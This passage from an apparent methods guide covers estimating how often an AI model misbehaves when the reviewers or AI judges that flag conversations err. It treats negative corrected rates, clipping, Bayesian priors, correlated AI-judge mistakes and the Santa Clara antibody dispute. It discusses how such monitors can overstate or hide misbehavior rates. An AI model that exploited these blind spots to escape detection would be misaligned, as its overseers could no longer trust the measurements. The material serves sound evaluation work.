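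A value of z near zero doesn't rule out a mismatch. Suppose the verified negatives include too many borderline conversations, so that the measured false-positive rate is 1.45% instead of 1%. With 1,000 verified negatives, the test would detect this only about one time in five. More verified negatives from the same source would make the mismatch easier to detect. With 10,000, the corrected rate would be below zero 99% of the time, compared with 29% for a well-matched sample of the same size.

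Repeating one part of the study at a time also helps to locate the problem. If the reviewer is an AI judge, the easiest step is to run it on another random sample of traffic. If the estimate stays negative, that suggests a problem with the calibration sample. The evaluator can then draw new conversations at random from the traffic, have experts remove any that contain real misbehavior, and count how many of the rest the judge flags. If the false-positive rate is much lower than in the original sample, and chance doesn't explain the difference, this suggests that the original negatives were unlike the traffic.

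A history of monthly reviews can also indicate whether a negative estimate comes from the calibration sample or from that month's traffic sample. If the months share a calibration sample that happens to contain 13 mistakes instead of ten, about 98% of the monthly estimates will be negative, even though each month has its own traffic sample. A single negative month among many positive ones more likely reflects that month's traffic sample.

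Some calibration samples have almost certain labels but may not resemble the data being corrected. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many research papers AI wrote in 2023 to 2025. It measures its detectors' false-positive rates on papers from 2020 to 2022, which it treats as free of AI text. If human-written papers have since changed in topic or style so that the detectors flag fewer of them, the correction subtracts too much. In a field with few AI-written papers, the corrected rate could then fall below zero.

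Chance and a mismatch can also occur together. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four AI models to recommend items from a catalog and measured how often they suggested items that were not in it. An AI judge decided whether each title matched a catalog entry. For MovieLens, a catalog of 62,423 films, the models' uncorrected rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After correction, three of the four were negative.

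Ravikumar's published figures imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of 40 real titles. If invented titles count as positives, as misbehavior does in the running example, this is a false-positive rate of 2.5%. It exceeds the three lowest observed rates and gives corrected rates of about −1.9%, −1.3%, −0.5% and 0.2%. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to a specificity based on only three labels. Those labels are the invented titles, because the study counts titles in the catalog as positives. In the running example's terms, they determine sensitivity, which cannot make an estimate negative.

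One mistake in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.1% to 13%, so chance could account for all three negative results. The judge had also rejected a far larger share of the labeled film titles (four of 43, or 9%) than of any of the four models' full lists, and a sample with more rejections tends to contain more mistaken ones. If one in four rejections is mistaken in the full lists, as in the sample, the false-positive rate is only about 0.4%, and none of the corrected rates would be negative.

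### What clipping does to averages and comparisons

Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero, which is called clipping or truncation. For a single study, this always brings the estimate closer to the true rate, which cannot be negative. In the running example, clipping reduces the typical error from 0.42 to 0.30 percentage points.

Clipping negative estimates to zero also makes the estimates too high on average. If many teams repeated the study, 41% would get negative estimates, averaging −0.30%, and the other 59% would get estimates averaging 0.37%. Together they would average 0.1%, the true rate. Changing the negative estimates to zero raises that average to 0.22%. Discarding them would be worse, raising it to 0.37%.

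The bias is largest when the behavior is rare. With the example's reviewers and sample sizes, the normal approximation gives:

| True rate | Studies with a negative estimate | Average estimate after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.52% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 0.22% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 0.17% |
| 0% | 50% | 0.17% |

If a developer cut the true rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average clipped estimate would fall by less than a quarter. For a model that never misbehaved, it would be 0.17% of conversations. Rosin and colleagues found the same upward bias in simulations with true rates of 5% or less and specificities of 95% or less. Without clipping, the average error was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario.

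Clipping can also erase a real difference between models. Suppose model A lies in 0.2% of conversations and model B in 0.1%, and the calibration sample they share contains 13 mistakes. If each model gets the expected number of flags, the corrected rates are −0.18% and −0.28%. Both rates are impossible, but the difference of 0.1 percentage points is correct because the correction subtracted the same excess from each. Clipping sets both rates to 0%, so the models look identical.

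Evaluators should therefore keep the unclipped values for any later average, trend or comparison. However, averaging reduces only the errors that differ between studies. For twelve monthly reviews, it would reduce the standard error from 0.42 to 0.12 percentage points if each review had its own calibration sample, but only to 0.40 if they all shared one.

### Reporting a single result

Balayla calls a negative estimate meaningless as a value of prevalence, but it still makes high true rates less plausible. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a guide for physicists, notes that when a quantity has a physical boundary, researchers usually report a specially constructed interval instead of an estimate plus or minus its standard error. It also recommends keeping the measured result separate from conclusions that draw on prior beliefs. Results from Bayesian models, which rule out negative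 rates through the prior, are conclusions of this kind.

With 108 flags and 13 false positives in calibration, the unclipped estimate is −0.28%, and the delta-method interval runs from about −1.2% to 0.65%. A short report could say the true rate is between 0% and 0.65%, or give only the upper limit. It should also include the raw counts (108 of 10,000 conversations, 13 of 1,000 negatives, and 40 of 50 positives) so that readers can calculate the unclipped estimate.

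Clipping an interval is misleading when the whole interval lies below zero. With 20 calibration mistakes, the interval's upper end would be just under 0%, and clipping both ends would give "0% to 0%", which looks like a perfect result even though the data fit the model badly. Reviewers with a 1% false-positive rate would make that many mistakes in only about one in 300 calibration samples, so the evaluator should suspect a mismatch. Until someone resolves it, p/Se is a safer upper limit because it does not depend on the specificity. Here it is 1.35% before allowing for sampling error.

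Some interval formulas fail when the corrected rate is near or below zero. Balayla gives the interval as θ ± 1.96√[θ(1 − θ)/n], which requires the square root of a negative number when the estimate θ is negative. Cai and colleagues describe a version of the delta method that works on the log-odds of the true rate, which keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. This version is undefined for a negative estimate, and its interval for a positive estimate can never include zero. On the first calibration data for the Santa Clara antibody survey, it gave 0.2% to 3.5%, while all the other methods they tried gave intervals that included zero. Because the method always excludes zero, the lower limit of 0.2% is not evidence that anyone in the county had been infected.

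Intervals centered on clipped estimates can also be too narrow. In one simulation, Rosin and colleagues weighted survey data to match a population with 80 groups, and clipping set 39% of the estimates to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate of 1% only 59% of the time, mainly because the intervals around those zeros were too narrow.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* clips the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%, the estimated false-positive rate of its AI judge. The judge recognized 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and wrongly matched 3 of 94 nonmatching pairs. Because the estimate is based on only three mistakes, it is very uncertain, and the real false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

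The judge found a match in 6.0% of pairs of comments by different human reviewers. The correction reduces this to 3.4%, with an interval from 0.0% to 7.7%. The lower end is zero because the bootstrap draws new calibration counts each time, and about 8% of draws have six or more mistakes among the 94 nonmatching pairs, which can make the corrected rate negative. Clipping negative rates to zero does no harm to the interval here, because it changes only the lower end, which would otherwise be below zero.

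The correction may still have subtracted too much. In 27 of the 94 nonmatching calibration pairs (29%), the two comments criticized the same part of a paper for different reasons, which makes these pairs easier to mistake for matches. By the judge's labels, only about 9% of the nonmatching human pairs were of this kind. If the judge made all three of its mistakes on these harder pairs, its false-positive rate on human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected rate would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%.

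### When the judge flags nothing

If a judge flags no conversations, the observed rate is zero and the numerator is Sp − 1, which is at most zero. When J is positive, the corrected rate is therefore zero or negative, however common the misbehavior is. In *Catching One in Five*, for example, the quality gate passed all 100 simulated conversations in which an AI agent took food and drink orders, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

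Nobody had measured the gate's specificity. If the evaluator assumes a sensitivity of 20%, the corrected rate is 0% at an assumed specificity of 100%, −5.3% at 99%, and −33% at 95%. These figures reflect only the assumptions, because the gate flagged nothing.

Running the gate on more conversations would not have helped. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule, and it did not use the quality scores from the AI judge that read the transcripts. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate failed none of them. An evaluator could instead count the judge's notes as flags, measure their sensitivity and specificity, and apply the formula to the observed flag rate.

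Even a gate that flagged some conversations would need a sensitivity measured in the right units. The human reviewers recorded a pattern when the same fault recurred across conversations, and in one batch the gate caught two of nine patterns, or 22%. But if a pattern occurred 50 times, a gate that flagged one occurrence could be counted as catching the pattern despite flagging only 2% of the defective turns.

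The paper illustrates the correction with a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of turns. Using its pattern-level recall of 18% to 22% and assumed specificities of 95% to 100%, it calculates true rates between 29% and 56%. If the turn-level sensitivity were only 12% and the gate made no false flags, the true rate would be 83%.

The 23 defects that human reviewers found in the silent batch do not give a rate either, because one conversation can contain several defects and one defect can appear in several conversations. To get a rate, the reviewers would have to count how many of the 100 conversations contained at least one defect.

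## Bayesian estimates of the true rate

The Rogan–Gladen formula can give an impossible rate, such as a negative one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the review and gives no probability to rates below zero. The analyst combines the prior with the counts from the review to get the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

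This rules out negative rates, but it doesn't add information about the reviewers. In the running example, the counts limit the true rate to below about 0.9%, and the prior largely determines where the estimate falls within that range.

### The model

The standard model, which Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, apply to medical tests, has one line for each count:

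flags in the traffic ~ Binomial(n, p), where p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

flagged verified positives ~ Binomial(m1, Se)

flagged verified negatives ~ Binomial(m0, 1 − Sp)

Binomial(N, x) is the distribution of the number of yeses in N independent trials that each have probability x of a yes. The first line is the misclassification equation with sampling error added. The other two lines describe the calibration sample.

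The *likelihood* is the probability of the actual counts for given values of θ, Se and Sp. With 108 flags in 10,000 conversations, 40 flagged positives out of 50 and ten flagged negatives out of 1,000, it is proportional to

p^108 · (1 − p)^9,892 · Se^40 · (1 − Se)^10 · (1 − Sp)^10 · Sp^990

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Gelman and Carpenter give θ, Se and Sp uniform priors, which treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and describe these priors as placeholders for better information.

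Analysts often use a *beta distribution* as the prior for an error rate because it works like extra calibration data. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is equivalent to adding one imaginary flagged negative and one imaginary passed negative. If the reviewer then wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 real negatives, the posterior distribution for the false-positive rate is Beta(11, 991), with a mean of 1.10%.

The traffic then lowers the estimated false-positive rate. A rate well above 1.08% would probably produce more than 108 flags even if the model never misbehaved, so the posterior gives such values little weight. With uniform priors, the mean rate falls from 1.10% to about 0.86%.

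### Why one observed rate is not enough

Without calibration data, very different combinations of values fit 108 flags equally well:

| True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected flags in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 98.92% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 98.999% | 108 |
| 1.35% | 80% | 100% | 108 |
| 10.8% | 10% | 100% | 108 |

*Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation* (Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2012) points out that one equation is not enough to calculate three unknown quantities. Statisticians say that the parameters are not *identified*. Reviewing more conversations would give a more precise estimate of the observed rate, but all four rows would still fit.

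A Bayesian model returns an estimate even without calibration data, but the estimate can be absurd. Suppose an analyst uses uniform priors for the true rate θ, sensitivity and specificity. Replacing θ with 1 − θ and swapping sensitivity with the false-positive rate leaves both the likelihood and the priors unchanged. The posterior for θ is therefore symmetric around 50%, and its mean is exactly 50% whether reviewers flag 108 conversations or none.

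The missing information has to come from a calibration sample or from informative priors on the error rates. Lewis and Torgerson insist that an analyst must be able to justify an informative prior, because it may strongly influence the result. They also describe designs that get the information from repeated testing. If three reviewers judge every conversation, their verdicts can form eight patterns. This gives seven independent counts, enough to estimate the true rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. But the reviewers must err independently, and with a true rate of 0.1%, only about ten of the 10,000 conversations would provide any information about sensitivity.

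### Computing the posterior

With only three unknowns, the posterior can be computed on a grid. The analyst lists a few hundred closely spaced values for each of θ, Se and Sp, and multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every combination. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the combination's posterior probability. The posterior probability of each value of θ is the sum over all combinations that include it. For rare behavior, the grid needs finely spaced values of θ near zero, because steps of one percentage point would skip almost every plausible rate.

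Models with more unknowns need simulation. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* moves at random through the possible combinations of values for the unknowns and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visits with θ above 0.5%, for example, estimates the probability that the true rate is above 0.5%. Free programs such as Stan and JAGS run the simulation from a short description of the model.

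Even a short program can contain mistakes. In *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman recounts typing specificity where the equation needed one minus specificity. He caught the mistake because the simulation ran badly and the results made no sense. A less obvious error might go unnoticed, so analysts should also run the program on invented data with a known true rate.

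Another method comes from Peter Diggle's 2011 paper, *Estimating Prevalence Using an Imperfect Test*, which allows for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity by averaging over their possible values. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) extends the method to tests with calibration counts. Baxter's program draws a false-positive rate and a sensitivity from their beta distributions, computes the posterior for θ as if both values were exact, and averages the results over 10,000 such pairs.

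Baxter's method differs from the joint model because it weights every pair equally, even one whose false-positive rate is well above the observed rate. In the running example, nearly half the pairs have a false-positive rate above the observed rate, and for those pairs most of the probability falls on true rates close to zero. With uniform priors, Baxter's method would give a posterior mean of about 0.2%, compared with about 0.33% for the joint model.

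### What the prior does in the running example

A normal approximation shows where the answer comes from. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.1% with a standard error, s, of 0.42 percentage points, so the likelihood for θ is roughly a bell curve with that center and width. A uniform prior keeps the part of the curve above zero and discards the rest. The mean of what remains is

posterior mean = 0.1% + s·φ(0.1%/s)/Φ(0.1%/s) ≈ 0.1% + 0.42% × 0.65 ≈ 0.37%

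where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left. The 95% upper limit is about 0.9%. (The joint model gives about 0.33% and 0.75%. Ten mistakes in 1,000 make a very low false-positive rate, and hence a high true rate, less plausible than the bell curve implies.)

Now suppose the developer believes before the review that misbehavior is rare, and uses an exponential prior with mean μ. Its density is proportional to e^(−θ/μ), so it is highest at zero and falls steadily. Multiplying a bell curve by this prior produces another bell curve of the same width, centered lower by s²/μ. With μ = 0.1%, the center moves down by 1.75 points to −1.65%. Only the far tail lies above zero, and its shape is almost that of the prior:

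| Prior on the true rate | Prior mean | Prior 95% upper limit | Posterior mean | Posterior 95% upper limit | Posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0% to 100% | 50% | 95% | 0.37% | 0.89% | 29% |
| Exponential | 1% | 3.0% | 0.31% | 0.77% | 20% |
| Exponential | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.095% | 0.28% | 0.3% |
| Exponential | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.03% | almost 0% |

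The review changes the estimate of the analyst who thought a rate of several percent was plausible, but barely changes the estimates of the two who already expected 0.1% or less. The estimate in the third row matches the true rate only because its prior had the right mean.

With the third prior, the traffic mostly provides information about the reviewers' false-positive rate. If the true rate is almost certainly below 0.3%, nearly all 108 flags must be mistakes, and the 10,000 conversations can be treated as a large sample in which almost every conversation is clean. This reduces the uncertainty about the false-positive rate from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.1.

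A confident prior can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the true rate is 1%, ten times what the developer expected, and reviewers flag 179 conversations, the number expected at that rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1%. With the exponential prior of mean 0.1%, the posterior mean is only 0.16% and the 95% upper limit is 0.45%, less than half the true rate. Under this prior, most of the extra flags are treated as false positives that the calibration sample, by chance, failed to predict.

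Better calibration makes the choice of prior matter less. With 63,000 verified negatives and unlimited traffic, an estimate of 0.1% would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The posterior mean would be 0.10% with the uniform prior and 0.08% with the exponential prior with mean 0.1%.

### Reporting sensitivity to the prior

An evaluator should report the posterior for several priors that readers might hold, next to each prior's own mean and upper limit. Here the evaluator could report that the true rate is probably below 0.9% under each of the four priors, and that the data cannot distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Speybroeck and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results for several scenarios for the error rates, and would call the result an "informed" prevalence instead of a true one.

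Software can automate part of the check. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) uses *power-scaling*, which slightly strengthens or weakens the prior or the likelihood and measures how far the posterior moves. In the running example, doubling the weight of the exponential prior with mean 0.1% lowers the posterior mean from about 0.1% to 0.05%, while doubling the weight of the likelihood barely changes it.

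The choice of interval also matters when the rate is near zero. A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, so its lower end is always above zero. With the uniform prior, the interval runs from 0.02% to 1.0%, but the lower end being above zero is not evidence of misbehavior. Gelman and Carpenter prefer the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which can start at zero.

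If an evaluator uses last month's posterior as this month's prior, and both reviews rely on the same calibration sample, the calculation counts that sample twice. It is safer to fit both months in one model and enter the calibration counts once.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute over this kind of correction concerns the Santa Clara survey. Eran Bendavid and colleagues recruited about 3,330 volunteers through advertisements and tested them for COVID-19 antibodies on April 3 and 4, 2020. Of these, 50 (1.5%) tested positive.

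The team posted a preprint on April 11. After weighting the volunteers to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, and correcting for test errors, it estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people. This was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. The estimate also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks. Members of the team soon explained the findings in newspapers and on national television, according to Gelman's column *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* in the magazine *Chance*.

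The test had detected 103 of 122 known infections. Its two false positives in 401 uninfected samples gave a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the 50 positives. But a test with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, enough to account for all 50, would give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. This uncertainty mattered more after weighting, which increased the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.8%, as if 94 people had tested positive.

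Critics objected to the recruitment, since people who suspected they had been infected may have been more eager to volunteer. They also objected to the confidence intervals and to the weighting, which ignored age and spread 50 positives over 58 zip codes. A Johns Hopkins review concluded that the data did not support the claim of dramatic under-reporting, because a modest change in the assumed specificity would change the conclusions.

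Baxter reanalyzed one of the preprint's three scenarios, where the team had estimated an infection rate of 2.75%, with an interval from 2.0% to 3.5%. Baxter applied the weights after the correction instead of before it and got 1.9%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.5%. The posterior had a second peak at zero, which the delta method cannot represent. Replacing the uniform prior on the false-positive rate with Beta(1, 99) nearly removed that peak and raised the lower limit to 0.27%. This change has the same effect as adding 98 known negatives, all classified correctly, to the sample of 401, which is a substantial addition.

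On April 27 the team issued a revision that pooled 13 studies of specificity (16 false positives in 3,324 samples) and three of sensitivity (130 detections in 157 samples). *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the revision's corrected rate as 1.2% before weighting (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after (interval 1.3% to 4.7%).

The pooled figure combines studies with very different results. Seven of the 13 specificity studies had no false positives among 2,412 samples. The other six had 16 among 912, or 1.75%, which is higher than the positive rate in the survey. Grouping the studies by result exaggerates the difference, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If the false-positive rate had been 0.48% in every study, the largest, with 1,102 samples, would have had no false positives only about one time in 200. Gelman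 and Carpenter cite an analysis by Will Fithian that found the studies incompatible with a constant specificity.

### Letting error rates vary

A *hierarchical model* lets each study have its own error rates while assuming that they come from a common distribution. For specificity, Gelman and Carpenter write

logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

where j numbers the studies and logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)], a scale without limits at 0% and 100%. The average is μ, and σ measures how much the studies differ. If σ is zero, all studies share one specificity, as the Santa Clara team assumed. If σ is very large, each study says nothing about the others. The model estimates σ from the data, a compromise called *partial pooling*.

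Partial pooling has the largest effect on small studies. In Gelman's first version of the analysis, a study with 29 correct negatives out of 31 has a raw specificity of 93.5%, which the model raises to 96.2%. A study with 368 out of 371 stays at about 99.2%. The Santa Clara survey had no verified samples of its own in this model, so its specificity could lie anywhere in the range the other studies make plausible.

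The result depended heavily on the prior for σ. With a weak prior, the 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of volunteers had tested positive. The upper end was high because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies. The model therefore allowed for a test that detected only a tenth of infections, in which case 15% of people could be infected while 1.5% tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and tightened the priors so that sensitivity in a new study would usually be between 78% and 87%. This narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

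| Analysis | Weighted to match the county? | Range for the infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | Yes | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Revised preprint | No | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Revised preprint | Yes | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| Bayesian, first calibration data | No | 0% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, revised data, constant error rates | No | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Bayesian, revised data, varying error rates, weak priors | No | 0% to 16% |
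| Bayesian, revised data, varying error rates, stronger priors | No | 0.1% to 2.1% |

With constant error rates, the Bayesian and conventional intervals for the revised data are almost the same. The assumption that specificity varies lowers the bottom of the range, and the 13 studies support that assumption. The unweighted rows can't establish the county's rate, because the individual data needed to redo the weighting were not available.

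Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible both with the team's claims and with almost no infections. In the *Chance* column, Gelman adds that the claims might still be true, since weak evidence for a rate does not show that it is wrong. When the team published the survey as *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), they kept the pooled specificity and the weighted estimate of 2.8%, now with an interval from 1.3% to 4.2%. They estimated 53,000 infections, or 23,000 without weighting, compared with about 1,200 confirmed cases. The unweighted figure is about 19 times the confirmed count, well below the first preprint's 50 to 85 times.

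### Several reviewers

The same model applies to several human reviewers or AI judges, with j indexing reviewers instead of studies. If a reviewer has judged just 30 verified negatives and made no mistakes, their estimated false-positive rate is close to the group's average instead of 0%, while the estimate for a reviewer with thousands of verified negatives stays close to their own observed rate.

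Differences between reviewers matter most when someone judges the traffic without having taken part in the calibration. If ten people judge equal shares of both the calibration sample and the traffic, their average false-positive rate is the same in each, however much they differ. But suppose a new reviewer takes over, and reviewers' false-positive rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 on the logit scale. About two-thirds of new reviewers would then have false-positive rates between 0.6% and 1.6%. With 108 flags, a false-positive rate of 0.6% gives a corrected misbehavior rate of about 0.6%, and one of 1.6% gives about −0.7%. Having the old reviewers label more negatives would not narrow this range.

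A hierarchical model could also relax the assumption that a judge has the same error rates on every AI model it reviews. Fiedler identifies this assumption as the condition for reusing one calibration sample. Each AI model would have its own false-positive rate, partly pooled with the others. With three or four AI models, though, σ would be as poorly known as it was for sensitivity in Santa Clara, and the prior on σ would determine much of the result.

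AI judges often give a score, which a Bayesian model can use without reducing it to a yes or no. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) divide scores into bins and estimate how often positives and negatives fall into each. The share of traffic in bin k is then θ·a_k + (1 − θ)·b_k, where θ is the true rate and a_k and b_k are the shares of positives and negatives that fall into that bin. With two bins, this is the misclassification equation. In their tests, the method gave narrower intervals than existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labeled sample grew relative to the unlabeled one.

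The default prior needs changing for rare behavior because it acts like one imaginary negative added to every bin. With 1,000 verified negatives, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated false-positive rate in the highest-scoring bin, as much as the entire true rate in the running example.

### How Bayesian intervals perform in simulations

In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on almost a million simulated studies. They drew 1,000 combinations of true rate, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, and simulated 1,000 studies for each. True rates ranged from 0% to 100% and error rates from 0% to 40%. Each study tested 50 to 2,000 units, and the calibration samples had 50 to 5,000 positives and 50 to 5,000 negatives.

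The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. So did Lang and Reiczigel's intervals, which were slightly longer and slightly conservative. Four older methods, including Rogan and Gladen's own interval, contained it much less often. Lang and Reiczigel's intervals do well partly because they add imaginary cases to each calibration sample, which amounts to the Bayesian step of putting uniform priors on sensitivity and specificity.

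The posterior mean was a slightly more accurate point estimate than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Its advantage was clearer in studies where the Rogan–Gladen estimate was negative. Setting a negative estimate to zero always leaves it too low, whereas the posterior mean's errors were spread roughly evenly around zero.

The simulation provides little evidence about rare behavior. Flor and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly from 0% to 100%, so only about one of their 1,000 combinations would have had a rate below 0.1%, and they report no separate results for low rates. The design also favored the Bayesian method, because its prior on the true rate was the same uniform distribution.

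The uniform prior does badly when the true rate is 0.1%. If many teams repeated the running example, the normal approximation implies that their posterior means would average about 0.42%, which is about four times the true rate and almost twice the average of the clipped estimates. The typical error of the posterior mean would be 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for the clipped estimate. The 95% upper limits would almost always be above the true rate, so they are conservative.

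### The case for and against

The strongest practical argument for a Bayesian model is that it handles every source of uncertainty in one calculation. An evaluator can add reviewers, months or calibration studies without deriving a new variance formula, and can calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds a safety threshold. Gelman and Carpenter also argue that depending on assumptions is unavoidable. The Santa Clara team's pooled analysis assumed that specificity did not vary, which is a stronger and less visible assumption than either of the priors on σ.

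Few researchers use these models. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025) examined 314 surveys of COVID-19 antibodies and found that only 72 mentioned any correction for test errors. Of those, 41 used the Rogan–Gladen formula and 23 used a Bayesian method.

A serious objection to Bayesian models is that they can make bad calibration data look acceptable. Speybroeck and colleagues consider a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity that gives 25 positives among 500 people. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is about −7% (the paper misprints it as −48%), while their Bayesian model gives 0.48%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1.7%. The assumed specificity is almost certainly wrong, because a test with 90% specificity should give at least 50 positives on average and would give 25 or fewer less than one time in 5,000. The negative estimate makes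 this problem obvious, but Speybroeck and colleagues present the Bayesian result as an advantage.

The same thing can happen in a review of AI conversations. Suppose half the verified negatives are borderline, and reviewers wrongly flag 46 of the 1,000. With 108 flags in the traffic, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −4.7%. The joint Bayesian model with uniform priors gives about 0.06%, which looks like an ordinary result for a well-behaved AI system. But to fit the data, the model lowers the false-positive rate from the measured 4.6% to about 1.4%, which is a warning sign. An evaluator should therefore compare the posterior error rates with the calibration counts, and also report the unclipped Rogan–Gladen estimate. Flor and colleagues advise against any correction until someone has resolved such a conflict.

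Complex models bring problems that are harder to see. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated an antibody survey of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne, 77 of whom tested positive. The survey's analysts had used Gelman and Carpenter's approach to adjust for postcode, age, sex and other characteristics. As they added these characteristics one at a time, the estimated infection rate kept falling towards zero.

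Adjusting for an unrepresentative sample can legitimately change the estimate. To check whether this explained the decline, Kuh and colleagues had the model predict the rate among the donors themselves, where no such adjustment applies, and found the same decline. They traced it to weak priors on the effects of the characteristics. Each added characteristic made the model pool the groups more strongly, which changed the estimated specificity and so lowered the estimated infection rate. Baxter's method would keep the added characteristics from affecting the specificity, because it takes the error rates from the calibration data alone.

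An evaluator who wants separate misbehavior rates for each topic, language or type of user would face the same risk. The evaluator can check for it by fitting the three-count model first. For Melbourne, the simple correction gives 1.3%, so an estimate that falls far below that as the model becomes more complex needs an explanation.

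## Rechecking flagged cases and other estimators

The corrections described so far, Bayesian or not, estimate the number of false flags without removing them. An evaluator can also have someone reread the 108 flagged conversations and remove the 100 false flags. For a rare behavior, this usually helps more than correcting the total, and it takes far less work than collecting tens of thousands of verified negatives.

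### Requiring a second flag

Suppose a conversation counts only if a second reviewer, as accurate as the first, also flags it. If the two reviewers make errors independently, they both wrongly flag a clean conversation with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. They both catch a real case with probability 0.8 × 0.8, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. The 10,000 conversations then produce about 6.4 correct flags and 1 false flag. Precision rises from 7% to about 86%, and the observed rate is 0.074%.

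That rate is 26% below the true 0.1%, but over repeated studies its typical error would be about 0.04 percentage points, including both the undercount and chance, compared with 0.42 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimate from a single review. A second review removes most of the false flags, and therefore most of the uncertainty about their number.

The evaluator can still correct the two-flag rate by treating the pair as one reviewer with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99.99%. With a calibration sample of the same size, the standard error would be about 0.07 percentage points.

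Requiring two flags makes the observed rate less accurate when the behavior is common. At a true rate of 10%, a single review gives an observed rate of 8.9%, and the two-flag rule lowers it to 6.4%.

### When both reviewers make the same mistake

The figure of 86% depends on the reviewers' errors being independent, but reviewers, like the members of a panel, tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of borderline conversations, reviewers wrongly flagged 9.1% of the borderline tenth and 0.1% of the rest. Even if two reviewers err independently within each kind, they will both flag about eight clean conversations, not one. If the second reviewer repeats 30% of the first one's false flags for any reason, 30 false flags survive and precision is only about 18%:

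| Second review | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 | 7% | 1.08% |
| Independent errors | 6.4 | 1 | 86% | 0.07% |
| Independent within borderline and ordinary conversations | 6.4 | 8.3 | 44% | 0.15% |
| Repeats 30% of false flags | 6.4 | 30 | 18% | 0.36% |

AI judges probably share more mistakes than this. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis that found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between AI judges' verdicts, even among tasks with the same true outcome and records of similar length. Two of the judges were built on the same model. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 1% of clean conversations and their errors have a correlation of 0.41, the second will repeat about 42% of the first one's false flags.

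Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote over repeated runs of one AI judge can make errors more likely, as it can with human panels. If a judge flags a particular clean conversation on 70% of runs, a majority vote over three runs will flag it 78% of the time.

The evaluator should therefore measure the two reviewers' combined error rates instead of multiplying their individual ones. Rechecking the ten false flags in the calibration sample gives only a rough estimate. A second reviewer who repeats 10% of false flags would bring precision down to 39%, but would still have about a 35% chance of repeating none of those ten.

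### The audit identity

Experts who check flagged conversations can measure precision directly, without knowing the reviewers' sensitivity or specificity. To get the true rate, they also need the miss rate u, meaning the share of unflagged conversations that contain the misbehavior. Reviewers have either flagged a real case or not, so

θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × u

In the running example, this is 1.079% × 7.4% + 98.921% × 0.02%, or 0.08% + 0.02%, which gives the true rate of 0.1%.

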